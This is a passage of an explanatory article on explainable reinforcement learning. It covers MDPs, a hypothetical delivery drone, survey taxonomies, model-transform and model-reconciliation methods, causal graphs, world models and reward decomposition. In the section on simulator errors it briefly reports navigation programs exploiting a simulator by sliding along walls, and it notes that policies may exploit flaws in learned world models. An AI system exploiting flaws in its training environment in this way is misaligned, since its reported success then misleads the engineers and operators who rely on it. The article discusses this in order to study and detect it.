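# Explaining the environment, task and policy of reinforcement learning systems to their operators

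## What there is to explain about a learned controller

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being given the right answers. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that it more often takes actions with good long-run results. The method's best-known early successes were in games, and researchers have since applied it to robots, driving and air traffic management. Researchers call the trained program an agent, but "controller" is a better word when the program steers a machine.

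Most of these controllers now contain a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Combining reinforcement learning with a neural network is called deep reinforcement learning. An engineer can print out every value and still not know why the machine turned left. This is a problem for the engineer and a worse one for the operator, the person who supervises or works with the system once it is in use. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation system that sends a driver on an odd detour without a reason. The detour may only be a way around a traffic jam, but the driver cannot know that.

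Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to give reasons for a learned controller's actions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the recent interest to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which at first focused more narrowly on programs that learn from labelled examples. Methods for explaining such programs only partly carry over to reinforcement learning. They can mark the inputs that most influenced a single action, as they would for a program that labels photographs. But Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that this does not explain how the action serves the long-term objective or what is supposed to happen next.

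### The formal model

The standard statement of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Qing and colleagues write it as a tuple of five parts:

$$M = \langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states, or possible situations. For a drone, a state might consist of position, speed, battery charge and wind. $A$ is the set of actions open to the controller. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, which gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

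A policy, $\pi$, is the rule the controller uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, $\pi(s) = a$. A stochastic policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in a given state.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, each reduced according to how far off it is. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 ten steps ahead is worth about 90 now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth about 35, so changing only $\gamma$ can turn a controller that works toward distant rewards into one that favors immediate ones.

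The Q-value attaches an expected return to a particular choice:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

It is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Training aims at an optimal policy $\pi^*$, one whose Q-values no other policy can beat. Those best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

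$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best follow-up action, $b$, averaged over the states that might come next. The equation combines $P$, $R$ and $\gamma$ into a single number, so an operator who sees only a low Q-value for "fly on" cannot tell whether it comes from dangerous weather, a harsh penalty or both.

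The training algorithm learns about $P$ and $R$ only from samples of what happened when the program acted. Sometimes the sensors give the controller only part of the state, so it has to act on these partial observations. Researchers call this a partially observable MDP.

### Three problems of explanation

The definition suggests a way to sort what an operator might need to know.

An environment explanation covers the distinct situations in the model ($S$), the available actions ($A$), and how actions change the world ($P$). It can describe the environment as someone modelled it or as the program encountered it in training. These descriptions can differ because a simulator may include a storm that never occurred in a training flight.

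A task explanation covers the reward function $R$, the discount factor $\gamma$, and the goals and constraints the designers meant them to express. It describes what the system is supposed to achieve and which trade-offs the reward makes worthwhile.

A policy explanation covers $\pi$: what the trained system does in which situations, and what drives its choices.

This division follows from the parts of the MDP and is not a standard taxonomy. It is useful because people change the environment, task and policy in different places, often in different departments, and an explanation of one gives little help in repairing another.

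### A drone that turns back

Suppose a delivery drone is flying from a depot to a customer's landing pad when, halfway there, it turns round and brings the parcel back. The operator sees nothing wrong. Three quite different sequences of events could lead to this turn, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

The drone earns 100 points for a delivery. It loses 400 for a forced landing with a flat battery and half a point for each percentage point of charge it uses. From the midpoint, flying on uses 30 percentage points of charge and flying home uses 20, because the wind is then behind the drone. The designers think one flight in twenty will meet a headwind strong enough to force the drone down. If we ignore discounting over so short a time, flying on is worth $0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 400 - 0.5 \times 30 = 60$ points and turning back is worth $-0.5 \times 20 = -10$, so the drone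 should fly on.

| History | Value of flying on | Value of turning back |
|---|---|---|
| As the designers intended | 60 | −10 |
| Strong headwind on one training flight in four | −40 | −10 |
| Battery penalty of 12 per percentage point, not 0.5 | −285 | −240 |
| Fault in learning: the network's estimates | −30 (correct value 60) | −10 |

In the windy history, the simulator produced strong headwinds five times as often as the designers supposed, and turning back is the right response to that weather. The operator needs an environment explanation of how often the second half of this route went badly in training. The repair depends on the real weather. If strong headwinds are rare, the engineers should correct the simulator and train again. If they occur on one flight in four, the drone needs no repair, and the operator's understanding of the route has to change. Baier and colleagues describe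 a family of methods from automated planning, called model reconciliation, that are meant to correct such misunderstandings about the task or the machine. They add that very little work has applied those methods to reinforcement learning.

In the battery history, the weather is as everyone believed, but somebody set the penalty for using charge so high that it outweighs the reward for any delivery. A description of the wind would be accurate but useless here. Showing the parts of the value separately would help, because the battery term would stand out. One method for doing this is reward decomposition, which splits the reward into named components before training starts. Fixing the problem means deciding on priorities, and that decision belongs to whoever has the authority to say how much a delivery is worth.

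In the faulty history, the weather and reward were as intended, but the network got the answer wrong. Perhaps the midpoint of this route lies over a river, and most training flights that crossed water happened to start with a weak battery. The network would then have associated low value with water instead of with the battery's charge. A policy explanation would have to show that link, for instance by comparing the controller's output over water and over fields at the same charge. The engineers would respond with more varied training flights or a different input.

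A repair that looks reasonable can fail if it addresses the wrong cause. In the windy history, removing the battery penalty gives flying on a value of −25 and turning back a value of 0, so the drone still turns back. In the battery history, removing every forced landing from the simulator leaves flying on at −260 and turning back at −240, so the drone turns back there too. In the faulty history, either change would mean retraining the drone with no assurance that this would remove the link between water and low value.

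In principle, engineers can tell the histories apart by working out what the best possible policy would do with the same $S$, $A$, $P$, $R$ and $\gamma$. If it would also turn back, the cause lies in the environment or the task, and changing one while holding the other fixed shows which. If it would fly on, the fault is in what the controller learned. With four numbers, this takes only arithmetic. For a real drone, nobody can compute the best policy exactly, so engineers would have to approximate it, for example with a planner or a second training run. Causes can also combine, so moderately bad weather and a moderately high penalty can turn a drone back when neither would alone.

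An operator's surprise is weak evidence of a defect, because randomness makes a controller harder to predict even when nobody has made a mistake. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a simulated taxi with fuel consumption and changing traffic, and notes that uncertainty about the traffic makes even an optimal policy difficult for an observer to anticipate.

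### How published surveys divide the field

Most surveys divide the subject differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and reports no consensus on a taxonomy. It sorts methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023), written with operators in mind, separates explaining a policy from explaining objectives. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2024) uses the system's components as its categories, namely the inputs, the models of transitions and rewards, and the decision-making. The table compares these divisions with those of Baier, Milani, Qing and their colleagues.

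| Survey | Main divisions | Where they cut across environment, task and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Saulières | Policy, sequence, action | Human-readable MDPs count as policy explanation; reward decomposition comes under action |
| Baier and colleagues | Decision sequence, algorithm, environment | Rewards and discount factor belong to the environment; task and goals are influences on the decision sequence |
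| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance, learning process and MDP, policy level | Learned transitions and reward decomposition share one class; policy explanation spreads over the other two |
| Qing and colleagues | Agent model, reward, state, task | "Task" means the splitting of a job into subtasks; transitions have no class of their own |
| Vouros | Policy and objectives, each explained globally or for one response; inspection of internal models | The environment is a given condition, not a separate thing to explain |
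| Glanois et al. | Inputs, transition and preference models, decision-making | Transitions and rewards go together; the state description stands apart from the transitions |

Some of these differences are only in vocabulary. What Qing and colleagues call reward-explaining methods cover much of what falls under the task here, so matching the word "task" across the two schemes would mislead a reader. The difference with Baier and colleagues is more substantial. They place the reward under the environment because they treat the whole MDP as the agent's model of its world. This is natural for a mathematician or a programmer, because in a typical simulator the same piece of code returns both the next state and the reward. It is less convenient for an operator, because it groups things that somebody chose and can revise, such as the penalty for using battery charge, with things no one can change,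 such as the wind.

The environment gets the least attention. Milani and colleagues leave out papers that explain only the environment, since their survey is about how the agent learns and behaves. In Vouros's formulas the environment $E$ is always given, and the explanation concerns the policy or the objectives within it. Both are sensible ways to limit a survey, but the case they make easiest to overlook is the windy drone, whose policy is faultless for the weather it was trained in.

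Other papers divide the field differently. *A Survey of Interpretability Research Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives four levels from the MDP: action, feature, reward and policy. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) uses feature, state, dataset and model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies methods by scope, reliance on the underlying model, time of explanation and audience.

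Qing and colleagues criticise Milani and colleagues' scheme because its categories overlap. For example, it places policies written as readable programs under feature importance, although they also help explain long-term behaviour. The same criticism would apply to a division into environment, task and policy. In a chart of Q-values by reward component, the labels describe the task, but the numbers describe the policy, since every Q-value depends on which policy is followed afterwards. The division is more useful for sorting an operator's questions than for classifying papers.

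### Operators, developers and certifiers

A good explanation for one person can be worthless to another. Vouros contrasts machine-learning experts and system developers, who need to see the inner workings of the algorithms, with operators, who need to know how the system reached a decision that is not obvious. Operators also have to judge when to trust the agent, when to take control and when to give it further advice. He wants explanations to give them what he calls qualitative understanding, in terms from their own trade, without covering "where do the numbers come from". A lengthy explanation may be unacceptable during an emergency, however accurate it is.

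The drone's operator might want one line on a screen, such as "Strong headwind likely ahead, charge insufficient." The developer wants the logged state, the Q-values for both actions and a rough count of training flights that passed through similar states. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, Bekkemoen (2024) aimed to help readers find methods by the questions that different stakeholders ask, which is probably how most people outside the field would want to look them up.

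A certifier works for, or on behalf of, an authority that must decide whether a product meets its safety requirements. Certification is the authority's formal finding that it does. The certifier needs to know whether the drone will behave acceptably across all the conditions of its approved use, including those in which no one has yet flown it, so an explanation of a single flight is of little use. Developers in many safety-critical industries address this need with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An explanation can enter a safety case only as evidence for a specific claim, and what certification rules accept as evidence is a separate question.

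### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

An engineer can make a policy readable from the start by training a short list of rules or a small decision tree instead of a large network. This is interpretability by design, which many authors call intrinsic interpretability. The engineer can also train a network first and explain it afterward, which is called post-hoc explanation. Among the works on interpretable policies that Saulières tabulates, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 build a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate an unreadable policy. Half of the surrogates are decision trees.

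A model's form alone does little to guarantee that a person can understand it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2021 preprint) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its operation. By that definition, a very deep decision tree is not simulatable, but a neural network with only a few hidden nodes may be.

Researchers disagree about whether readable policies perform worse. Milani and colleagues mention a method that trains a "soft" decision tree, which has gradual transitions instead of yes-or-no branches, and then converts it into an ordinary one. The conversion reduces performance somewhat. But Vouros warns developers against assuming any general trade-off, and cites a conjecture that opaque models are usually no more accurate than a well-designed interpretable one. The answer may vary with the problem. Safety also matters, because a readable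 policy that flies the drone worse may not be an improvement.

Anyone who explains a controller after training has to consider fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what the policy computes or does. Qing and colleagues express a surrogate's fidelity as a distance $D(\pi_{\text{RL}}, \pi_{\text{XRL}})$ between the original policy and the explainable one. Vouros adds that fidelity can be local, holding only near the situation being explained.

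A surrogate with high average fidelity can still mislead. Suppose the drone turns back in one situation out of a hundred. A surrogate with the single rule "always fly on" matches it 99 per cent of the time but does not explain why it turns back, which is the only behaviour the operator asked about. Milani and colleagues add that a surrogate that learns by imitation depends on the states in the example runs, so it may fail in new states. They also note that, however good the match, a person is reading an approximation and not the original policy.

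They are even more worried about explanations in fluent language. Some researchers collected actions paired with human-written reasons and trained a program to produce similar reasons. The program's explanations can be plausible without being valid, and an operator may come to trust the agent on grounds unrelated to how it decides.

### Two senses of evidence of understanding

"Evidence of understanding" can mean evidence that people understand the controller, or evidence that the controller responds to the right features of its task. Researchers test for the two in different ways.

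The most direct test for people is to show them how the controller behaves, then ask what it will do in a new situation. Qing and colleagues list this as user prediction and give the formula $\sum_N |a_{\text{pred}} - a_{\text{RL}}|^2 / N$. They call the result a hit rate, but as written it measures error, so lower is better. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a version from recent work on robots, in which students watch demonstrations of a policy, take tests at intervals, and may get extra demonstrations and further tests after wrong answers. A questionnaire about confidence does not measure how well someone can predict the controller, because a participant can feel sure and still predict badly.

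Engineers can test the controller without human participants by changing its inputs. Glanois et al. want engineers to inspect a system before deployment for signs that its decisions rest on meaningful relations, ideally causal ones, and not on spurious features. Vouros describes masking or disturbing some features to see how the responses change. If the drone over the river flies on as soon as someone replaces the water in its camera image with grass, the engineers have found the fault.

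Passing one test does not mean passing the other. Operators who had watched the faulty drone for a month might predict perfectly that it turns back at every river, and so understand the controller even though it is wrong. Another drone might weigh charge and wind correctly and still baffle its operator each time. A certifier could want both kinds of evidence to support different claims, using prediction tests where safety depends on a person stepping in at the right moment and input tests where the drone must operate without human help.

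Formal evaluation of explanations has been scarce. Qing and colleagues list 21 works on agents that are readable by design and record how each was evaluated. All 21 report the agent's performance and describe the explanation, and the survey treats that description as an informal measure. One work asked people to predict what the agent would do, one measured fidelity, and one checked whether the result held up under disturbance. Four years later, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still noted a lack of systematic, user-independent criteria for how explainable a trained policy is.

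## Environment: a simulated taxi that takes an unexpected route

Engineers who want to know why a controller did something odd can change one feature of its environment, retrain it and see whether the odd behavior persists. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, turned this into an automatic search. Their running example is a taxi in a small grid world. It can move in four directions, pick up its one passenger and drop them off. Every action brings a small penalty, and a delivery brings a large reward. Walls block some routes, and the taxi needs fuel to move.

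Someone watching knows the actions and the rewards but not that the taxi needs fuel. She expects it to head for the passenger, but it drives to a fuel station in a different part of the grid.

To explain the detour, a program first edits the model so that the taxi can drive through walls, then trains the taxi again. The taxi still makes the detour, so the walls are not what the observer overlooked. Next, the program edits the model so that the taxi can drive at any fuel level. After retraining, the taxi heads for the passenger as the observer expected. The explanation is that the taxi would have gone straight to the passenger if it had not needed fuel.

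### The three parties and the test for a match

Finkelstein and colleagues call the taxi the actor and the person watching the observer. The explainer is the program that edits the model, and it may be part of the same system as the actor. Written with $L$ for the actor's learning algorithm, the problem has four ingredients:

$$\langle M, L, \tilde{\pi}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$$

$M$ is the MDP, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the anticipated policy (what the observer expects the actor to do), and $\mathcal{T}$ is a finite set of permitted changes to the MDP, called transforms. The actor is represented by a learning algorithm rather than a finished policy because the explainer has to produce a new policy for every edited MDP. The anticipated policy can be partial; for example, the observer may have expectations about only the first few moves.

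An edited model may have different states and actions from the original, so the explainer needs a function $\phi$ that translates states and a function $\psi$ that translates actions. The retrained policy $\pi'$ matches the observer's expectation if, for every state $s$ that the expectation covers,

$$\psi(\tilde{\pi}(s)) = \pi'(\phi(s))$$

The actor must take the expected action in all those states. The test requires a single action in each state, so for a stochastic policy the explainer can use the most probable action.

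This test would be worthless if it allowed every transform, because relabelling states and actions can make any policy match any other. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore require transforms that are meaningful to the observer, and they prefer the smallest change that produces a match. In their experiments, they measure the size of a change by the number of single elements changed.

### Kinds of transform

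Planning researchers invented most of these transforms to make hard problems easier to solve. Here, a transform is a guess about what the observer has overlooked or misunderstood.

| Transform | Change to the model | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition relaxation | Drops something an action requires, such as fuel | The observer did not know of the requirement |
| Precondition addition | Adds a requirement | The observer believes in a requirement that does not exist |
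| Delete relaxation | Ignores an action's effect of making some fact false | The observer did not know of that effect |
| Single-outcome determinisation | Keeps one outcome of an uncertain action, often the likeliest | The observer overlooked the other outcomes |
| All-outcome determinisation | Lets the actor choose the outcome | The observer did not realise that chance decides |
| State-space reduction | Merges states that differ only in some feature | The observer ignored that feature |

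Merging states takes some arithmetic, because the merged state needs transition probabilities of its own. The explainer gives each original state a weight $w(s)$, with the weights in each group adding up to 1, and averages:

$$P_{\text{merged}}(h \mid g, a) = \sum_{s \in g} w(s) \sum_{s' \in h} P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are groups of original states, each merged into a single state. Rewards are also a weighted average. Suppose the tank is either full or empty, with equal weights. The taxi can move only when the tank is full, so in the merged state it moves half the time. Hiding the fuel level therefore turns the fuel constraint into random breakdowns, whereas precondition relaxation removes the constraint. The two transforms could lead to different routes, so "ignore the fuel" is too vague an instruction for the explainer.

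### The search

The right transform is not known in advance, and several may be needed, so the explainer builds a tree with the original model at the root, where each branch adds one transform. At each node it trains the actor and applies the test. Like Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, the search always continues from the sequence with the smallest total change so far. The first match it finds therefore has the smallest total change, provided that the sizes of the changes are additive and no extra transform brings the model back towards the original.

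Testing combinations of transforms can take a lot of computing. There are 1,350 ways to choose one to three transforms from a set of twenty, even when their order doesn't matter. Finkelstein and colleagues trained their actors for 600,000 to a million episodes in each environment.

They tried several shortcuts. The explainer can start retraining from the policy it already has, and begin with the states that the change directly affects, such as the squares beside a removed wall. It can also test transforms in groups. If removing every wall at once makes no difference to the policy, it skips testing the walls individually. Grouping saves time but no longer guarantees that the explainer will find the smallest explanation.

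### What the experiments measured

Finkelstein and colleagues used twelve simulated environments. These included the taxi, a frozen lake on which the actor may slip, versions of planning puzzles such as Sokoban and the Towers of Hanoi, and two environments in which several actors had to avoid colliding. Their main measure was the satisfaction ratio, the share of states in which the retrained actor did what the observer expected, counting only states that the expectation covered. They also recorded how long the search took.

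The basic search achieved the highest ratios, but in one planning puzzle it took more than seven times as long as the version with all the shortcuts. That version achieved a ratio of at least 84 per cent in every single-actor environment. With several actors, the shortcuts lowered the ratio by up to 10 per cent.

No people took part. The observer was a planning program that computed the best policy for a model with some features missing, such as a taxi world without fuel. The explainer's transforms included removing those same features, so in many cases a good answer was among the transforms from the start. This is a fair test of whether the search can find it. But a human observer might expect the wrong thing for a reason nobody had thought to include, and might not understand the transform when she saw it. Finkelstein and colleagues leave translating the transforms into ordinary language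 to later work.

### What the answer is about

The taxi example changes only the rule about when the taxi can move, and keeps the reward and the learning algorithm the same. If the taxi's behaviour also changes, the explanation is about the environment. The framework would also allow an explainer to edit the reward, which would give a task explanation instead.

The same result could also occur if the first round of training had gone wrong, as with the drone that had learned to associate water with low value. Retraining might repair the fault whatever the transform was, and the search would wrongly attribute the repair to the transform. A sensible control is to retrain a few times in the unedited model. If the detour sometimes disappears there too, the fuel constraint has not explained it.

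The method needs a model of the environment that the explainer can edit, but the model doesn't have to be complete. For the taxi and two other environments, Finkelstein and colleagues first had to learn the transition probabilities from data. The observer must also be able to say which actions she expected in particular states, since "I didn't expect that" is not enough. Because the method requires repeated retraining, it is better suited to a review after an incident than to an operator who needs an answer within seconds.

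### Model reconciliation

The taxi method resembles an older one in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from a written model of what each action requires and does. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple. Someone who does not know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down, and sees no point in the tucking. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

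In their formal version, the robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest one in the robot's own model, but in the person's model a cheaper plan exists. The explainer corrects the person's model, always towards the robot's, until it reaches a model $\hat{M}$ in which

$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the plan and $C^*$ the lowest cost of any plan. Telling the person every difference between the models would also achieve this, but might swamp them, so the program searches for the smallest sufficient set of corrections. A smallest set can come undone later. If the person learns of some further difference, the plan may again look wasteful. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that no later correction can upset, at the price of greater length.

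Finkelstein and colleagues edit the controller's model until its behaviour fits the expectation. Chakraborti and colleagues instead edit the person's model until the behaviour makes sense, which requires knowing what the person believes. They assume they know this. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, show why the person's beliefs matter with the example of a household robot that is asked for a cold drink and goes to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" is a good answer only if the person thinks there is still a drink in the refrigerator.

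Planning researchers have since relaxed the assumption. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for several possible user models at once. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users preferred some corrections to others that were equivalent in theory.

Baier and colleagues remarked that little of this work has reached reinforcement learning, though they consider it just as relevant there. The obstacle is probably that most learned controllers have no written list of requirements, as a planner does, to compare with a person's beliefs. Finkelstein and colleagues get round this by giving the explainer a model that the controller does not have.

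### A causal graph for StarCraft II

Another way to avoid retraining is to learn an approximate account of causes and effects while the controller trains, and answer questions from it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, did this for an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. They drew a graph by hand of which variables affect which others. Each arrow belongs to an action, so the arrow leading to the number of supply depots applies only when the agent builds one. They then used regression on the agent's recorded experience to estimate the strength of each effect. They call the result an action influence model.

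Suppose a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The program traces the chain of effects from each action to the rewards. It also estimates when building barracks would have been the better choice, which in this example is when the agent has three depots instead of one. The answer mentions only what differs and the goal: the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings. The program leaves out the middle of a long chain to keep answers short.

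Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four equal groups. One group saw explanations from the causal graph, and another saw a more detailed version that included the game's smallest actions. A third group was told only which variables an action was likely to increase, and the fourth got no explanations. After five clips of play, each person watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong answer earned nothing.

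| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal graph did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. The gains are evidence that people understood the agent better, but they are modest, since a person who answered "I don't know" eight times would have scored 8, only slightly less than the group without explanations.

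The results show no significant difference in trust on any of the four questions, which covered confidence, predictability, reliability and safety, although the abstract gives the impression that causal explanations also did better on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that more interaction may be necessary, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case higher trust would have been a mistake.

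The method depends on the hand-drawn graph, and data cannot restore an arrow that the designer leaves out. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the arrows from recorded play, although experts still choose the variables. In a test on MicroRTS, a small strategy game, eight experienced players predicted what would happen next. They got eight out of eight answers right with the graph and four out of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and too small for a statistical comparison.

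A graph learned this way reflects the agent's policy as well as the environment. One graph by Zhang and colleagues shows heavy units and ranged units reducing each other's numbers because of how the agent divides its production, not because of a rule that one unit destroys the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their graphs surrogates of the policy's behaviour. An operator who read the arrows between these units as a rule of the game would misjudge an opponent with a different strategy.

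### Explanations from a learned world model

Some reinforcement learning systems learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change after each action, and practise on its predictions. The model can estimate what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, but that estimate alone does not explain to a user why the agent did not take that action.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network that predicts backwards in time. The user names the action they wanted. The ordinary world model predicts the state that would have followed, and the reverse model predicts the state that would have come before that one. This shows the user how the world should have looked for the agent to take the desired action. A user who cannot retrain the agent may still be able to change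 its environment, for example by moving a chair out of its way.

Singh and colleagues asked 70 people to find out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a game-like kitchen. In each of four scenarios, somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the generated pictures. They had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with a one in 16 chance of guessing both. Those who saw the pictures were right 64.86 per cent of the time, compared with 26.52 per cent for the others. In the hardest scenario, somebody had removed an object that the recipe did not need, and the figures were 27.03 and 3.03 per cent.

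Part of this large difference may come from the study's design. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one fixed kitchen, so that any change would confuse it. The pictures come from networks trained on the same experience, and probably show something close to the original kitchen. The participants' task was therefore close to spotting the difference between two images. A warehouse that looks different every day would have no single original to show. The reverse model also learns to reconstruct earlier states, but no step checks what the policy would do in them. An engineer could add this check by running the policy on the generated state to see whether it takes the desired action.

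Trust rose in this study (p ≈ 0.034), unlike in the StarCraft II study. But the participants had just watched the agent fail four times, so more trust may not have been the right response.

### When the model is wrong about the world

All these explanations come from a model of the environment, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the simulated taxi burns one unit of fuel per square and its tank holds 10 units. The trip to the passenger and on to the destination is 14 squares, so the taxi has to refuel. If the real taxi burns half as much, the trip takes only 7 units and the detour for fuel wastes time. The explanation will still be that the taxi would have gone straight to the passenger if it had not needed fuel.

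The fuel explanation correctly describes why the controller makes the detour, because the controller learned in the simulator and the simulator's fuel rule does cause it, but it is false as a reason for making the detour on a real road. The observer who thought that fuel was no problem was right, and the explanation might lead her to abandon that belief. Model reconciliation has the same risk, since every correction moves the person's beliefs towards the machine's model.

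Robots can learn to exploit errors in a simulator. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in a widely used simulator, and ran nine navigation programs in both. The correlation between success in the simulator and success in the laboratory was only 0.18. The main reason was that the programs had learned to cut corners by sliding along walls in the simulator, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. A few changes to the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844.

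A search over transforms could have helped here. If the explainer had made the simulated robot stop on contact and retrained it, the shortcut should have disappeared, and the developers would have learned that it depended on a flaw. But somebody would have had to list "stops on contact" as a transform first, and an operator looking at a robot stuck against a wall would be unlikely to suggest it.

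Some errors are out of reach of any such list, because a transform cannot relax a constraint that the simulator never had. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load and varies with temperature and age. If a real drone lacks power on a cold day for that reason, no edit to a simulator without voltage drop will reveal it. They define the gap in dynamics between simulator and world as

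$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_r}\left[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $M_r$ is the real environment and $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The average runs over states and actions that occur in reality. An answer to "why not the other action?" depends on actions that the controller did not take, and a small average gap says little about those.

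Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measured this second kind of error directly. They changed an action slightly, recorded the true change in the outcome, $\Delta$, and compared it with the change the world model predicted, $\hat{\Delta}$:

$$AP = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

One world model was trained on successful demonstrations of two simulated robot tasks, and another on similar demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Both predicted the robot's state about equally well. The model trained with noise was about 16 per cent better at predicting the effect of a changed action when the robot pushed a cube, and about 48 per cent better when it inserted a peg. A model trained only on good actions can therefore seem accurate but still predict the effects of alternative actions poorly. Measuring these effects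 requires restarting from exactly the same state, which so far is possible only in simulation.

Errors also build up when a world model predicts many steps ahead. *WoVR* (2026), on training robots inside a learned model, describes predictions that look plausible but are physically wrong, sometimes showing a success that never happened. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit such flaws. It recommends judging a learned environment by whether it ranks policies correctly and leads to real improvement, as well as by how realistic it looks. If a controller was trained in the same learned model that is later used to explain its actions, the two share their errors, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

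One remedy is to let the person correct the machine. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, did this with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that combines a planner's model of actions with a language model. When the robot explains that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot updates its record. In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 78.79 per cent of the failures caused by an unmet requirement. Some mistakes occurred because the language model sometimes mistook a kitchen cabinet, listed under its IKEA product name, for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the score for unmet requirements to 92.4 per cent. The system has not yet been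 tested with users, and it corrects facts about a scene, not the learned weights of a policy.

A certifier could use a transform that produces a match to support a narrow claim, for example that the detour in a particular version of a simulator depends on the fuel rule and not on the walls. A claim about real roads would need separate evidence, such as fuel consumption measured on real vehicles over the same kinds of trip. Claims about real air traffic based on the encounter models behind the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, or on the digital twin of UK airspace, would likewise need a comparison with recorded flights.

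## Task: splitting a flight controller's reward into its parts

Reward decomposition splits a reward into named parts, which would have exposed the delivery drone's excessive battery penalty. Researchers first used it to speed up learning. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the named parts to explain a program's decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) then showed how to learn the parts accurately and keep the explanations short.

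### Comparing two actions part by part

The designer lists the types of reward, $C$, and the environment returns a separate reward for each type. The agent still maximises the total, but it learns a Q-value for every type:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

$Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$ is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type $c$. To explain why the agent chose $a_1$ and not $a_2$, a program subtracts one set of Q-values from the other:

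$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

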